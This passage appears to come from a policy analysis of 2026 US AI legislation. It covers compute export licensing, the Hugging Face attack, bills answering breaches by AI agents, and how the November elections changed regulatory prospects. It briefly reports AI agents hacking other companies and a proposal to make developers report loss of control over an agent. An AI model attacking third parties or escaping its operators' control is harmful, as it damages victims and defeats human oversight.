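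These measures come closer than any of the domestic bills to tying a license to computing power. Under the November rule, a supplier without a license must refuse a customer based on who the customer is and how much computing it wants. The government adopted this mechanism for Chinese companies, but the Sanders, Hawley and Romney proposals never required it for American ones. This is partly because Commerce can already license sales under export controls, while a domestic license would need a new statute. Competition with China also makes export limits easier to support than domestic ones, and the customers affected by export limits do not vote in American elections.

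The China argument alone does not explain why export limits advanced, because it was just as strong in 2025, when the GAIN AI Act failed. In November 2026, Huang left his post at Nvidia for 11 days after a scandal involving him and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take him back, which strengthened the bipartisan push for restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia entered the final negotiations with much less influence than a year earlier.

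### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of regulation a real incident to cite. Later that month Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which included the emergency power missing from their June draft. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the attack influenced them. In September Sanders and Casar cited the attack in support of their superintelligence bill, and Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported.

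The attack did not produce a vote. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress might plausibly act before the elections only on a "relatively toothless" measure about AI's electricity costs, and even that had to wait until November.

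Most of the bills that Crowell & Moring connect with recent breaches by AI agents rely on lawsuits and standards. A bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them, and Trahan has a similar bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for using agents securely. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would make developers report any loss of control over an agent. An attack by one company's agents on another company is an obvious case for liability, which may be why so few members responded to the breaches by proposing a license.

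### What the November elections changed

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved many local limits on data centers, about 33 of some 45 measures by Landes's count and more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's. As Landes points out, those voters mainly objected to utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of support for licensing AI models.

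Several members of the new Congress have promised strict rules:

- Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and to create an independent AI safety agency.
- Representative Ro Khanna of California plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards exists, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems.
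- Representative-elect William Lawrence of Michigan called for a pause on AI development.
- Representative-elect Scott Wiener, the author of S.B. 1047, proposes independently verified safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers.

Khanna's plan implies that someone must authorize a system, so it may amount to licensing. Wiener's plan does not imply this, although he once wrote the strictest frontier AI bill that any state legislature had passed. None of the four is reported to have promised to make cloud providers check their customers or to put any other new duty on compute suppliers.

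Other members are looking for a bill both parties can accept. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline for an AI safety law on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

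With 56 senators, Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. If Trump vetoes it, they will need 67 votes in the Senate, 11 more than they have, and up to 290 in the House, 31 more than they have. The House could pass Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act without Republican votes, but the Senate would need some, and the bill no longer includes the broad preemption that many Republicans have sought since 2025.
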